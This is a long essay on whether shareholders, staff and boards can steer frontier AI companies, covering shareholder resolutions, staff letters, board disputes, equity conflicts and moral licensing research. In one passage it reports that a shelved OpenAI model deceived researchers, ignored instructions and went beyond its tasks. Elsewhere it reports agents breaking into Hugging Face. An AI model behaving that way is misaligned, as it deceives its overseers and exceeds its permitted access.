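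Extinction risk gives diversified investors an even better reason to vote for caution, because it threatens them too. Suppose a pause at one AI company would cost its shareholders $500 billion and lower extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points. The investor with the $500,000 portfolio would lose about $5,000. If a life is valued at $10 million, the reduction in their own risk of death would be worth $10,000, so even a selfish investor should vote for the pause. A founder with 2% of the company would lose $10 billion for the same personal benefit.

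In practice, voting may achieve much less. Broccardo and colleagues assume that the vote binds the company and that everyone knows how large the harm is. But many shareholders doubt that AI could kill everyone, and some would expect a rival to cancel out the benefit of a pause. Proposals also cost money to organise, and other shareholders can't outvote founders who control most of the votes.

In the model, voting works best when most investors care at least slightly about others. If most are purely selfish, they will vote for pollution, and selling may do more good because the minority who care can lower the share price. But a worried person who has only a few shares and is unlikely to get a binding vote can expect to change very little by voting or selling.

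### One seller and many

The model also shows why a boycott by many people can achieve more than the same number of isolated refusals. If a fraction $m$ of investors will hold only clean companies, the fraction of companies that clean up is

$$f = m - k \times m(1-m)$$

where $k$ is the cost of cleaning up divided by the reward investors require for the risk of owning a company. When $k$ is high, other investors absorb the shunned shares easily. If $k$ is 0.9, the result is

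| Investors who refuse | Companies that clean up |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 27.5% |
| 100% | 100% |

Doubling the boycott from 10% to 20% triples its effect, because fewer indifferent investors remain to buy the shares. If $k$ is 2, the boycott has no effect until more than half of all investors join.

Boycotting one company is even less effective. Broccardo and colleagues point out that if people sell one company's shares and buy those of others that do the same harm, the remaining investors can make the opposite trade, so prices don't move. Someone who sells Anthropic to buy Alphabet may therefore have no effect on either company's cost of capital.

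Few people would join a boycott for its direct effect. Using DuPont's figures, Broccardo and colleagues calculate that nobody would sell unless some investors valued other people's welfare at least 4% as much as their own, while voting requires almost no concern for others. If investors care enough, persuading one large fund to sell can lead many others to sell too. Because a private sale persuades nobody, an individual who wants to start a boycott has to sell publicly and explain why.

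Broccardo and colleagues expect boycotts by workers and customers to follow similar rules, but such boycotts can have more effect when companies find workers or customers harder to replace than shareholders. Leading AI researchers probably are harder to replace. On the rough figures used here, $125,000 of entirely new investment brings dangerous AI forward by about four seconds, compared with about two hours for one additional researcher. Even if the industry would have done 80% of that researcher's work anyway, someone who owns AI shares and has the skills to train frontier models should worry far more about the job than about the shares.

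## Whether insiders and shareholders have changed what companies do

Earning to influence means taking a job or a stake in an AI company partly to gain a say in what it does. People who do this hope that one better decision by the company will outweigh whatever their own work or money adds to the danger. They could be right, since a six-week delay at one company may offset the work of a few dozen researchers. But companies change course for many reasons, and it is rarely obvious that pressure from a worried employee or shareholder was one of them.

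### Letters from staff

The best-documented success concerned military AI, not extinction. In April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. About a dozen people resigned. In June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, and a few days later it promised not to build AI for weapons.

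Google's staff almost certainly caused this. They made a specific demand, and the company gave way within about two months, even though some executives had hoped Maven would lead to much more military business. But Palantir and other contractors carried on the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

The letter that AI employees published in July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, is harder to describe as pressure on the companies, because it demanded nothing of them and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an early count in which signatories made up about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Amodei signed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for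 safety slowdown* (2026).

Soares complained that the wording was too soft. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate, because it let people sign even if they disagreed about how bad the danger was and whether to slow down yet. Google's staff in 2018 had no such help from the company's leaders, but they asked for something Google could refuse.

Nolan reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training partly in response to their employees' concerns. But Altman said OpenAI had to pause because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an incident the company disclosed a week before the letter came out. The break-in is the more likely cause, at least at OpenAI. The pause was also short, and on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

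### A shelved model and a delayed one

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October 2026, is better evidence that insiders can change what a company does. In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

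Safety staff applied the pressure here, through a test that the model failed. There is little reason to doubt that the results caused the decision, since OpenAI gave up a major product launch and gained nothing obvious by inventing the reason. It is less clear that the company needed employees who fear extinction, because customers don't want a model that lies and opens their apps without permission, and a company that cared only about sales might also have withdrawn it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay lasted weeks.

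Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model came from its leadership. In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown him what a swarm of misbehaving agents might do once it was more capable. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

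When Amodei announced the delay, he said that its main purpose was to improve security and alignment, and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Neither of these reasons is pressure from employees, although he borrowed the staff letter's phrase for his title and linked to the letter. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he had also paused some model launches. The company had made its stock market debut less than two weeks earlier, so it already had investors' money.

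Readers of StanislavKrym's post about the announcement disagreed about how much Anthropic was giving up. One asked whether it had finished training one set of models and would spend the time refining them, as it might have done anyway. Another thought Anthropic could wait without losing ground because its Chinese rivals were falling behind and safety problems had slowed OpenAI by a similar amount. A third doubted that the pause was fake, because somebody inside would expose it. If that is right, employees who are willing to expose a false promise make a company's promises more believable, even if they never have to speak out.

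Amodei is the best example here of earning to influence. He fears AI, stayed in the industry and ended up with the authority to delay a frontier model. A chief executive without that fear might have trained the model on schedule. But a new recruit can infer very little from this about what they could achieve, because only one of Anthropic's thousands of employees is chief executive.

### Recruits who explain their choice

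Job candidates may have more influence than most employees. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. He asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it.

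This claim is plausible, since companies that compete for researchers have good reason to find out why they lose them. But it supports the strategy of the person making it, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give its rivals a false picture of what recruits care about.

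Even if Amodei is right, his argument doesn't show that people should join Anthropic. The pressure falls on the companies a candidate turns down, so someone who refused every offer and explained why could pressure all of them.

### Influence that loosened the rules

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause, which looks like a failure by insiders to influence the company. Employees who had joined because of that commitment either could not preserve it or didn't try. Mowshowitz also lists a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that, according to Calvin, has no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally.

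But a safety-minded insider did shape the result. Karnofsky, who had spent years funding work on AI risk before joining Anthropic, wrote at the time that he had pushed for the change for about a year and had led the work on the new policy. He thought the old commitments didn't suit a world in which rivals wouldn't stop. His account is unusually direct evidence of influence, though critics think he used that influence to make the company less safe.

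*Empire of AI*, by the journalist Karen Hao, describes a similar case at OpenAI before Anthropic existed. In 2019 Amodei, who was then leading safety research there, argued that the company should enlarge its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. Some colleagues preferred to go more gradually. Amodei won the argument, and OpenAI built GPT-3, which led researchers at Google and DeepMind to press for larger models of their own.

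Both men changed what a frontier company did, and both believed they were reducing the danger. Someone planning to earn influence therefore needs good judgement about what to ask for as well as the power to get it, since a mistake can do more harm when they have more influence.

### What a $30 million grant bought

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, so this was an explicit attempt to buy influence over AI safety.

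Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board until 2021. In that time OpenAI set up a profit-making arm, took $1 billion from Microsoft and built GPT-3. He may have improved decisions in private, but no public record shows what OpenAI would have done without him. The leverage from Open Philanthropy's grant also shrank quickly, since $10 million a year mattered much less to OpenAI once Microsoft was funding it.

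Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021. On November 17, 2023, she and three other directors fired the CEO, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. On paper, they had the power to do this because the nonprofit controlled the company, its directors owed investors no duty to make money, and Microsoft had no seat on the board despite having committed about $13 billion.

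The employees reversed the decision within five days. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to fire him, signed it too. Altman returned, and only one of the four directors who had removed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

Equity gave the staff a strong reason to sign. They had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year, and the sale might have collapsed if Altman stayed away. Money may not have been their main motive, since many admired Altman and the board gave them almost no explanation for firing him. But a board that wants to slow a company down needs its employees to stay, and equity gives them a shared interest in growth.

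Toner and Tasha McCauley, another departed director, concluded in *The Economist* in 2024 that companies' self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure to make profits. Their experience is strong evidence that a formal board majority is not enough, but weaker evidence that no board could succeed, because a better-prepared one would have explained itself and lined up support first.

### Who can vote at Anthropic

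Many of Anthropic's early investors got no formal say in the company. FTX's and Google's shares carried no votes, and Google's stake, about 14% of the company in early 2025, came without a board seat. These terms protected Anthropic from investors who cared only about profit, but they would have limited an investor worried about AI's dangers just as much.

Tallinn has not justified his own investment by pointing to shareholder votes. Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz funded, had a closer connection to Anthropic, because Luke Muehlhauser, a member of its staff, sat on the company's board until 2024. Moskovitz still thinks Anthropic is now racing. If one of its earliest and richest backers could not prevent that, someone with a few thousand dollars of shares shouldn't expect to.

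Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a separate channel for safety concerns. Its trustees own no equity in the company, but the founders gave them special shares that let them choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trustees' choices have included Jay Kreps, who runs a software company, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

The Trust avoids one of the problems that defeated OpenAI's board, since directors chosen gradually can earn the staff's trust. But under its original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust existed when Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, and outsiders can't tell whether the trustees objected and lost or agreed with Karnofsky. In no publicly known case have they forced the managers to accept a safety measure.

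### Shareholder resolutions

Owners of publicly traded shares can put a resolution to the company's annual meeting. Several have done so on AI, with these approximate results:

| Company and year | What the shareholders requested | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | A report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 21% |
| Apple, 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 38% |
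| Netflix, 2024 | A similar report | 43% |
| Amazon, 2024 | A board committee on AI | 10% |
| Meta, 2024 | A report on AI-generated misinformation | 17% |
| Alphabet, 2024 | A report on AI-generated misinformation | 18% |

All six shareholder proposals failed, and none concerned extinction or would have slowed a company down. Support was highest at Apple and Netflix, which did not lead in building frontier models and had less to lose from disclosure.

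The figures for Alphabet and Meta understate concern among ordinary shareholders. Alphabet's founders control about 51% of the votes. If they voted against the resolution, the 18% in favour came from the other 49%, so more than a third of the votes outside the founders' control supported it. That support doesn't make the resolution more likely to pass, because the founders hold a majority.

A shareholder proposal that loses can still embarrass managers into acting, though this effect is easy to overstate. Microsoft published its first report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after its shareholders rejected a proposal. The vote probably had little to do with the report, because Microsoft had already promised the White House in July 2023 that it would publish one.

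Anthropic's new shareholders haven't yet had an annual meeting. A vote there on a resolution for a binding pause under stated conditions would test Broccardo and colleagues' idea that investors who care slightly about others will vote for safety. Nobody has run that test at a frontier AI company.

### When safety leaders leave

OpenAI has repeatedly lost safety leaders. Amodei and several colleagues left around the end of 2020 and founded a competitor. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led a team on controlling superintelligence, resigned within hours of each other. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team.

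Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern across the technology industry in which idealistic employees run into obstacles and speak out, and the company then breaks up their team while announcing that its work is now everybody's responsibility. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation when they warn the public, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

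The departures of 2024 did win one quick concession. After Kokotajlo and others drew attention to agreements that tied former employees' equity to their silence, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. The demand was narrow, the practice was embarrassing, and the company lost little by dropping it. But the resignations did not restore the team or give it the computing power it had expected.

In 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports. Robinson's departure became public within about a week of the news that OpenAI had shelved Astra, so an insider can evidently find the culture intolerable even while the company's safety tests are working.

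These cases probably make inside influence look weaker than it is, because people who are winning arguments rarely resign, and managers who quietly change their minds seldom make the news. But the lack of reported successes isn't evidence of influence, and successes are easy to claim when nobody can check them.

### What followed Coxon's resignation

Coxon's departure in September 2026 had a much larger public effect than most departures. His resignation post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months.

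People had resigned with similar warnings before, but Nolan points out that this time Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly confirmed much of what Coxon wrote. A company can dismiss a former employee as disgruntled more easily than it can dismiss the head of its own alignment research. Coxon's success is therefore partly an argument for staying, provided that those who stay are willing to speak publicly.

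Solender counted dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, who quickly called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill requiring a human-operated "kill switch", Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee. Three senators from opposite sides of the debate worked together on another bill. But one senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and many Democrats were already talking about 2027. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency.

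President Trump largely dismissed the warnings as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026). David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated". Even so, Hallas credits the resignation with starting the new push for reform in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026).

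About three weeks after Coxon's post, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it was voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The public alarm may have hastened the accord, but the only evidence is the timing. A promise to press ahead is also close to the opposite of what Coxon wanted.

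Changes in company conduct are even harder to trace to Coxon. Within days of his post, Amodei called for a slower pace and promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic has since begun working with them. Coxon's post may have affected when Amodei published or how far his proposals went. But Amodei's stated reasons date from the summer, and METR had started studying Anthropic's research in August, before Coxon left.

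Coxon clearly got more people to pay attention, and probably changed what some legislators proposed. Nobody has shown that he delayed any model. Most employees who resign can expect to have less effect, because his post came soon after the Hugging Face break-in and just before two very large share sales, when journalists were eager for such a story.

He also gave up little influence by leaving. Someone with four months at a company has few allies there and no team to lose, while a senior researcher who resigns loses access that may have taken years to earn, and can make the gesture only once. But many who stay aren't using their access. In an interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon described colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and were just trying to make their own work as safe as possible. Accepting the race may be a good reason to do safety work, but people who stay on those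 terms aren't earning to influence.

### How anyone could tell

A change that a company would probably have made anyway is poor evidence that insiders caused it. The odds that they did depend on how much likelier their influence made the change:

$$\text{odds after the change} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{change} \mid \text{influence})}{P(\text{change} \mid \text{no influence})}$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that worried employees have real influence at OpenAI. If the company had an 80% chance of shelving Astra with their influence and a 60% chance without it, the decision raises that probability only to 57%. If Google had a 50% chance of giving up the Project Maven contract under pressure from its staff and a 5% chance without it, the same starting probability rises to 91%. These percentages are guesses, but they show why a costly decision that managers at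 first resisted is stronger evidence of influence than several popular ones.

Better evidence would come from records made before the outcome was known. An employee could write down what the company plans to do, what they want it to do instead, and how likely they think the company is to change course. A few successes would prove little, but a long record that included the failures would show whether employees were any good at changing the company's plans. Companies could also publish the objections staff raised before a major release and how managers responded. If Amodei is right about recruits, his rivals' hiring records should show candidates naming a practice shortly before the company adopted it.

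Outside evaluators with access to employees could check such records without publishing trade secrets. Otherwise the evidence tends to come out by accident. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the board fired him, and had written a 52-page memo about Altman for his fellow directors. The public learned this only two years later, when Sutskever had to testify in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

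## Whether pay, shares and good deeds distort judgement

People who stay at an AI company to influence it rely on judgements they make while the company pays them. Investors are in a similar position when they ask whether a company they partly own is careful enough. Three things could distort these judgements.

A person has a conflict of interest when a personal stake could bias a judgement they are responsible for making. Suppose a safety researcher holds $3 million of shares and has to say whether a new model is safe to release. If a delay would cut the share price by 10%, saying no would cost the researcher $300,000, so the researcher may keep quiet even when they know the model is dangerous.

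In motivated reasoning, a researcher comes to believe sincerely that a model is safe, and says so, because that conclusion is comfortable. Moral licensing is the hypothesis that doing something good makes people more willing to do something bad. For example, a researcher who has pledged half their shares to charity might feel entitled to worry less about releasing the model.

Selling the shares would end the conflict of interest, but it wouldn't stop the researcher from wanting to believe in the project. If selling felt noble enough, it might even make the researcher feel entitled to act less ethically afterwards.

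### The argument over Carlsmith's equity

When Carlsmith announced that he would take equity in Anthropic, a reader, Adam Scholl, asked why he was comfortable with this. Scholl thought that anyone with a say in how Claude behaves should make sure they wouldn't lose huge sums if they concluded that further training or release was unsafe. Ideally, people with influence over risk assessments would also sell their shares in other AI companies. He granted that this is difficult when AI is so entangled with the stock market, and that employees have much more influence over their own company's value than over other companies' value.

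Another Anthropic employee replied that equity barely affected their decisions. When they argued inside the company for something that would cost it money, they didn't notice their shares influencing them, and weren't sure they had ever thought about the shares at those times. They had considered irrevocably giving away all their equity, but mainly so that outsiders could point to one employee without this particular bias.

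A reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about the money is poor evidence that it has no effect. The employee agreed that outsiders should take this possibility seriously. The employee also listed influences they thought were much stronger, including their social circle, a secure, high-status job, a reluctance to hurt people's feelings, and the appeal of knowing things outsiders don't.

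The employee could be right, but introspection can't show whether they are. Someone who had changed their mind because of their shares, without realising it, would also honestly say the shares had no effect.

Carlsmith accepted much of Scholl's objection. He added that even an unbiased employee can see what would be best for the world and still prefer what is best for a shareholder. He thought this problem was worst among a company's leaders, who have the most equity and influence. But he didn't want to turn the money down casually. He could give some of it away, fund his own projects and help his family, and it would also give him security and freedom to choose his next job. He acknowledged that some of these reasons were not altruistic.

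He decided to accept the equity for now, keep discussing the question with colleagues and friends, and give the shares up later if his role or the wider situation changed. But the later decision will be harder to make impartially, because he will have spent longer among people who believe in the company and, if Anthropic does well, the shares will be worth more.

Others in the discussion thought colleagues distort judgement more than equity does. One reader agreed this might be true, but took it as a reason to refuse the equity and to plan for the colleagues' influence as well. That seems right, because equity can still bias someone's judgement even if colleagues bias it more.

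Equity also affects how other people hear a warning. Inside the company, a shareholder who argues for a costly delay can tell colleagues that they would all share the loss. Outside it, many people assume that talk of extinction is good for business, so they may find a warning more believable from someone who owns no shares.

### Judging a case from one side

Mock lawsuits give some of the best evidence on self-serving judgement, because experimenters can assign sides at random. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident. Half played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and half the defendant. Each student guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, and was rewarded for accuracy. Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle, with legal fees rising every five minutes.

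In the ordinary version, students playing plaintiffs expected the judge to award $21,783 more, on average, than students playing defendants did, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. When other students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the average gap was $4,676, and only 4% of the pairs failed to settle.

In earlier experiments that Babcock and colleagues describe, warning participants about the bias did not help. They expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. This is a good reason to doubt employees' claims that equity doesn't affect their judgement, and equally to doubt critics' claims that they are objective.

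*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concludes that the bias comes from people evaluating information selectively. It also describes a similar bias among teachers' unions and school boards negotiating in Pennsylvania, so it isn't confined to students playing a game. If the bias enters as people weigh the evidence, it matters whether they take a side before or after weighing it. Carlsmith considered himself lucky to have worked out and published his main views on AI before he joined Anthropic. That gives him some protection, but he now weighs all new evidence as an employee.

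The bias can appear without money. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, used a classroom exercise in which law students argued a real insider-trading case before a mock Supreme Court. He analysed answers from 391 students, whom he had randomly assigned to argue for the government, argue for the accused trader, or act as the judge. Afterwards, more than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than 20% of those who had argued for the trader.

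Most of the students had known their side for 40 minutes or less. Reminding some of them that they should now answer as a "neutral, sober observer" made no detectable difference. Spamann points out that this kind of bias persists after people have given up the role and no longer have a motive to favour their side, so it may not be motivated at all. An AI employee who refused equity would still have a side, and so might still have this bias.

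### How Bengio fooled himself

Bengio says that for a long time he played down the arguments of colleagues who thought they were all building something unsafe. He couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a solution in time. After ChatGPT appeared, he could no longer reconcile these beliefs with what he saw. He now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened earlier.

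Bengio may remember this as neater than it was, since people who change their minds have a reason to describe their former selves as deluded. But the admission is awkward for him, and believable. He blames his love of the work and doesn't mention money. If he is right about himself, a researcher on an ordinary university salary could make the same mistake.

A small bias can do a lot of damage to an argument with several steps. The case for keeping a careful company in the lead needs five premises to be true. Suppose someone without any bias would think each one 80% likely, and that the premises are independent. The chance that all five are true is then

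$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

If wishful thinking adds ten percentage points to each premise, the chance becomes

$$0.9^5 \approx 59\%$$

Nobody would notice such a change in a single premise, but making it in every premise turns an argument that is probably wrong into one that is probably right. Someone who wanted to reject the argument could just as easily lower the probability of each premise to 70%, which would give the whole argument a 17% chance of being true.

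### Whether disclosure helps

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which students guessed the value of a jar of coins they had seen only briefly, from a distance. Other students, who had studied the jar up close, advised them. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who secretly earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20. When the guessers knew about this incentive, advisers suggested about $24.

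The guessers made some allowance for the conflict, but not enough. They guessed about $17 when they didn't know of the conflict and about $18 when they did. The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the guessers to discount their advice, or because they felt that guessers who had been fairly warned could look after themselves.

Estimating the value of a jar of coins is very different from writing a safety report that hundreds of experts will read and criticise. The public should still know when the people vouching for a model own shares in the company that made it. But readers can't work out how much to correct for this, and disclosing the conflict doesn't remove it.

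### When OpenAI could cancel shares

OpenAI used equity to influence people's behaviour much more directly. Until May 2024, it asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. If they refused, the paperwork allowed OpenAI to cancel equity they had already earned. A safety researcher who resigned in alarm could therefore have to choose between keeping a fortune and warning the public.

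After the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the arrangement in Vox, Altman said he was embarrassed by it and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity. Within about a week, the company promised that it never would. It removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from their promises not to criticise it, except where it had made the same promise in return. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had included similar promises. It said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised concerns about safety.

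Kokotajlo refused to sign and spoke out, so the threat didn't silence everyone. It is hard to count the people who stayed quiet because of it.

The change ended the threat but left an ordinary conflict of interest. A former employee with $3 million of shares is free to publish a warning, but would lose $300,000 if the warning cut the share price by 10%. That is much weaker pressure than the old clause, because one critic will seldom move the price that far, while refusing to sign could have cost the employee all the shares.

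### Whether a good deed makes a bad one easier

The best-known experiments on moral licensing are about prejudice. In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001), Monin and Miller showed some Princeton students five sexist statements about "most women", including one that most women are not really smart. Other students saw milder versions about "some women", which are harder to reject. Both groups then said whether a man or a woman would be better suited to a job selling cement to building contractors.

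Men who had read about "most women" averaged 5.1 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no difference and higher numbers favoured a man. The average was 4.4 for men who had read about "some women" and 4.6 for men who had read no statements. Monin and Miller concluded that rejecting blatant sexism had made the men comfortable expressing a preference that might look sexist. Women's answers hardly differed between the groups.

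In a second experiment, participants who had the chance to choose a woman or a Black candidate for one job were then more likely to prefer a man or a white person for another. In the third, there was a similar effect even when the people hearing participants' opinions didn't know about the earlier good behaviour, which suggested that participants were reassuring themselves, not only managing their reputations.

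Researchers measure such effects with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by how widely individuals vary:

$$d = \frac{\text{average with a prior good deed} - \text{average without}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined the existing research and estimated $d$ at 0.31, where a positive number means that people behaved worse after a good deed. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a random person who has just done something good would behave worse than a random person who hasn't about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if licensing didn't exist.

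The review's dataset covers 91 studies and 7,397 people, or about 81 people per study. A study would need roughly 330 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31. When studies are this small, those that happen to find a large effect are the most likely to reach statistical significance, and journals are more likely to publish them. Blanken and her colleagues found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones.

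Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for this bias in two ways. Smaller, less precise studies tended to report larger effects, so the first method extended that trend to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. It gave an effect slightly below zero. The second method estimated how many unimpressive results were missing from the dataset, and gave an effect a little over half the size of Blanken's. Kuper and Bott suspect that the first estimate may be too low and the second too high.

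Attempts to repeat the experiments have mostly been discouraging. A project that ran the same study in many laboratories, with 3,134 people, found licensing, but the effect was about a sixth of the original size, as Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) note in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated Monin and Miller's second experiment online with 932 Americans. They found almost no effect when the choice involved ethnicity, and the opposite of licensing when it involved gender.

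One failed replication might be bad luck, so in *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) drew studies at random from the literature and repeated them online with two and a half times as many people. Of the 25 original findings, 73% had shown licensing. In the repeats, 8% did, 72% showed no clear effect, and 20% showed the opposite, with people behaving better after a good deed.

In the newest meta-analysis, *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) analysed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for publication bias, they found a sizeable licensing effect when participants knew that others could see what they did, and none when participants were unobserved. This may explain why so many online replications failed, since most people who take part in online studies are alone.

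| Evidence | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Monin and Miller's original effect | 0.87 |
| Replication in many laboratories | 0.15 |
| Xiao and colleagues, ethnicity | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Xiao and colleagues, gender | −0.50 to −0.38 |
| Blanken's meta-analysis | 0.31 |
| Kuper and Bott, corrected | −0.05 or 0.18 |
| Rotella and colleagues, unobserved, corrected | −0.01 |
| Rotella and colleagues, observed, corrected | 0.51 |

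The last figure is the most interesting but one of the least certain. It is based on 11 results from only 546 people, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between zero and 0.79.

### Good deeds that lead to more

Charities have long relied on the opposite effect, in which people who agree to a small request often become more willing to agree to a bigger one. In one experiment that Ferguson and colleagues describe, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood.

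A meta-analysis of 217 results from 31,242 people found both consistency and licensing. Studies in which a small helpful act preceded a larger request showed consistency, with an effect of 0.44. Studies that gave people a chance to do something bad, such as cheating, showed licensing, with an effect of 0.25. According to this meta-analysis, earlier ones missed much of the evidence for consistency because they included only studies whose authors had predicted licensing.

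In their review *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), Mullen and Monin concluded that people tend to keep behaving well when they connect a good deed with their values, and that licensing is more likely when they think concretely about what they did. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study in which good deeds that cost people something led to consistency, while free ones led to licensing. These distinctions are plausible, but much of the evidence for them comes from the same literature that has replicated badly.

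### From the laboratory to an AI company

Nobody has tested whether moral licensing affects safety researchers, or donors who profit from AI, but some results suggest that it might. Employees who pledge shares do so in front of colleagues, and licensing looks strongest when people are being observed. Most pledges are also promises to give later. In five results covering 553 people, Rotella and colleagues found an effect of 0.53 when participants had only intended to do something good, although they didn't correct that figure for publication bias. Donnelly and colleagues list an experiment in which people cheated more when they expected to give to charity afterwards.

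But the experiments measure small acts, usually minutes after the good deed, while someone may work at an AI company for years. The experiments also involve a good act followed by a separate bad one. A safety researcher's work is supposed to be the good act, and if it also speeds up AI, the same work does both good and harm. The researcher may be wrong about which effect is larger, but that would be an ordinary error or motivated reasoning, not moral licensing.

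Research on consistency suggests the opposite. An engineer who gives half of their shares to AI safety might come to see themself as someone who takes the danger seriously, and argue harder for caution at work. On present evidence, it would be unfair to trust donors less because they donate. If licensing depends on an audience, the greater danger may be that colleagues question a generous person less.

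The evidence for self-serving judgement is much stronger. The bias appeared within an hour in students with little or nothing at stake, and a warning didn't remove it. Nobody has measured how much it changes decisions at AI companies either, but people with millions of dollars and a career at stake are probably at least as prone to it as those students.

### What might help

The simplest remedy for the conflict of interest that shares create is to pay people in cash instead. This matters most for the small group who judge whether a model is safe. Anthropic has just raised more than $100 billion, so it could afford to replace their equity with cash of the same value. Carlsmith pointed out the danger of asking safety staff to refuse equity without replacing it. Equity is such a large part of their pay that this would be a big pay cut, which could push researchers who care about both safety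 and money into capabilities work.

Cash doesn't remove the fear of losing a good salary. Savings help, as does keeping expenses low enough to live on a smaller income, which Carlsmith said he would try to do.

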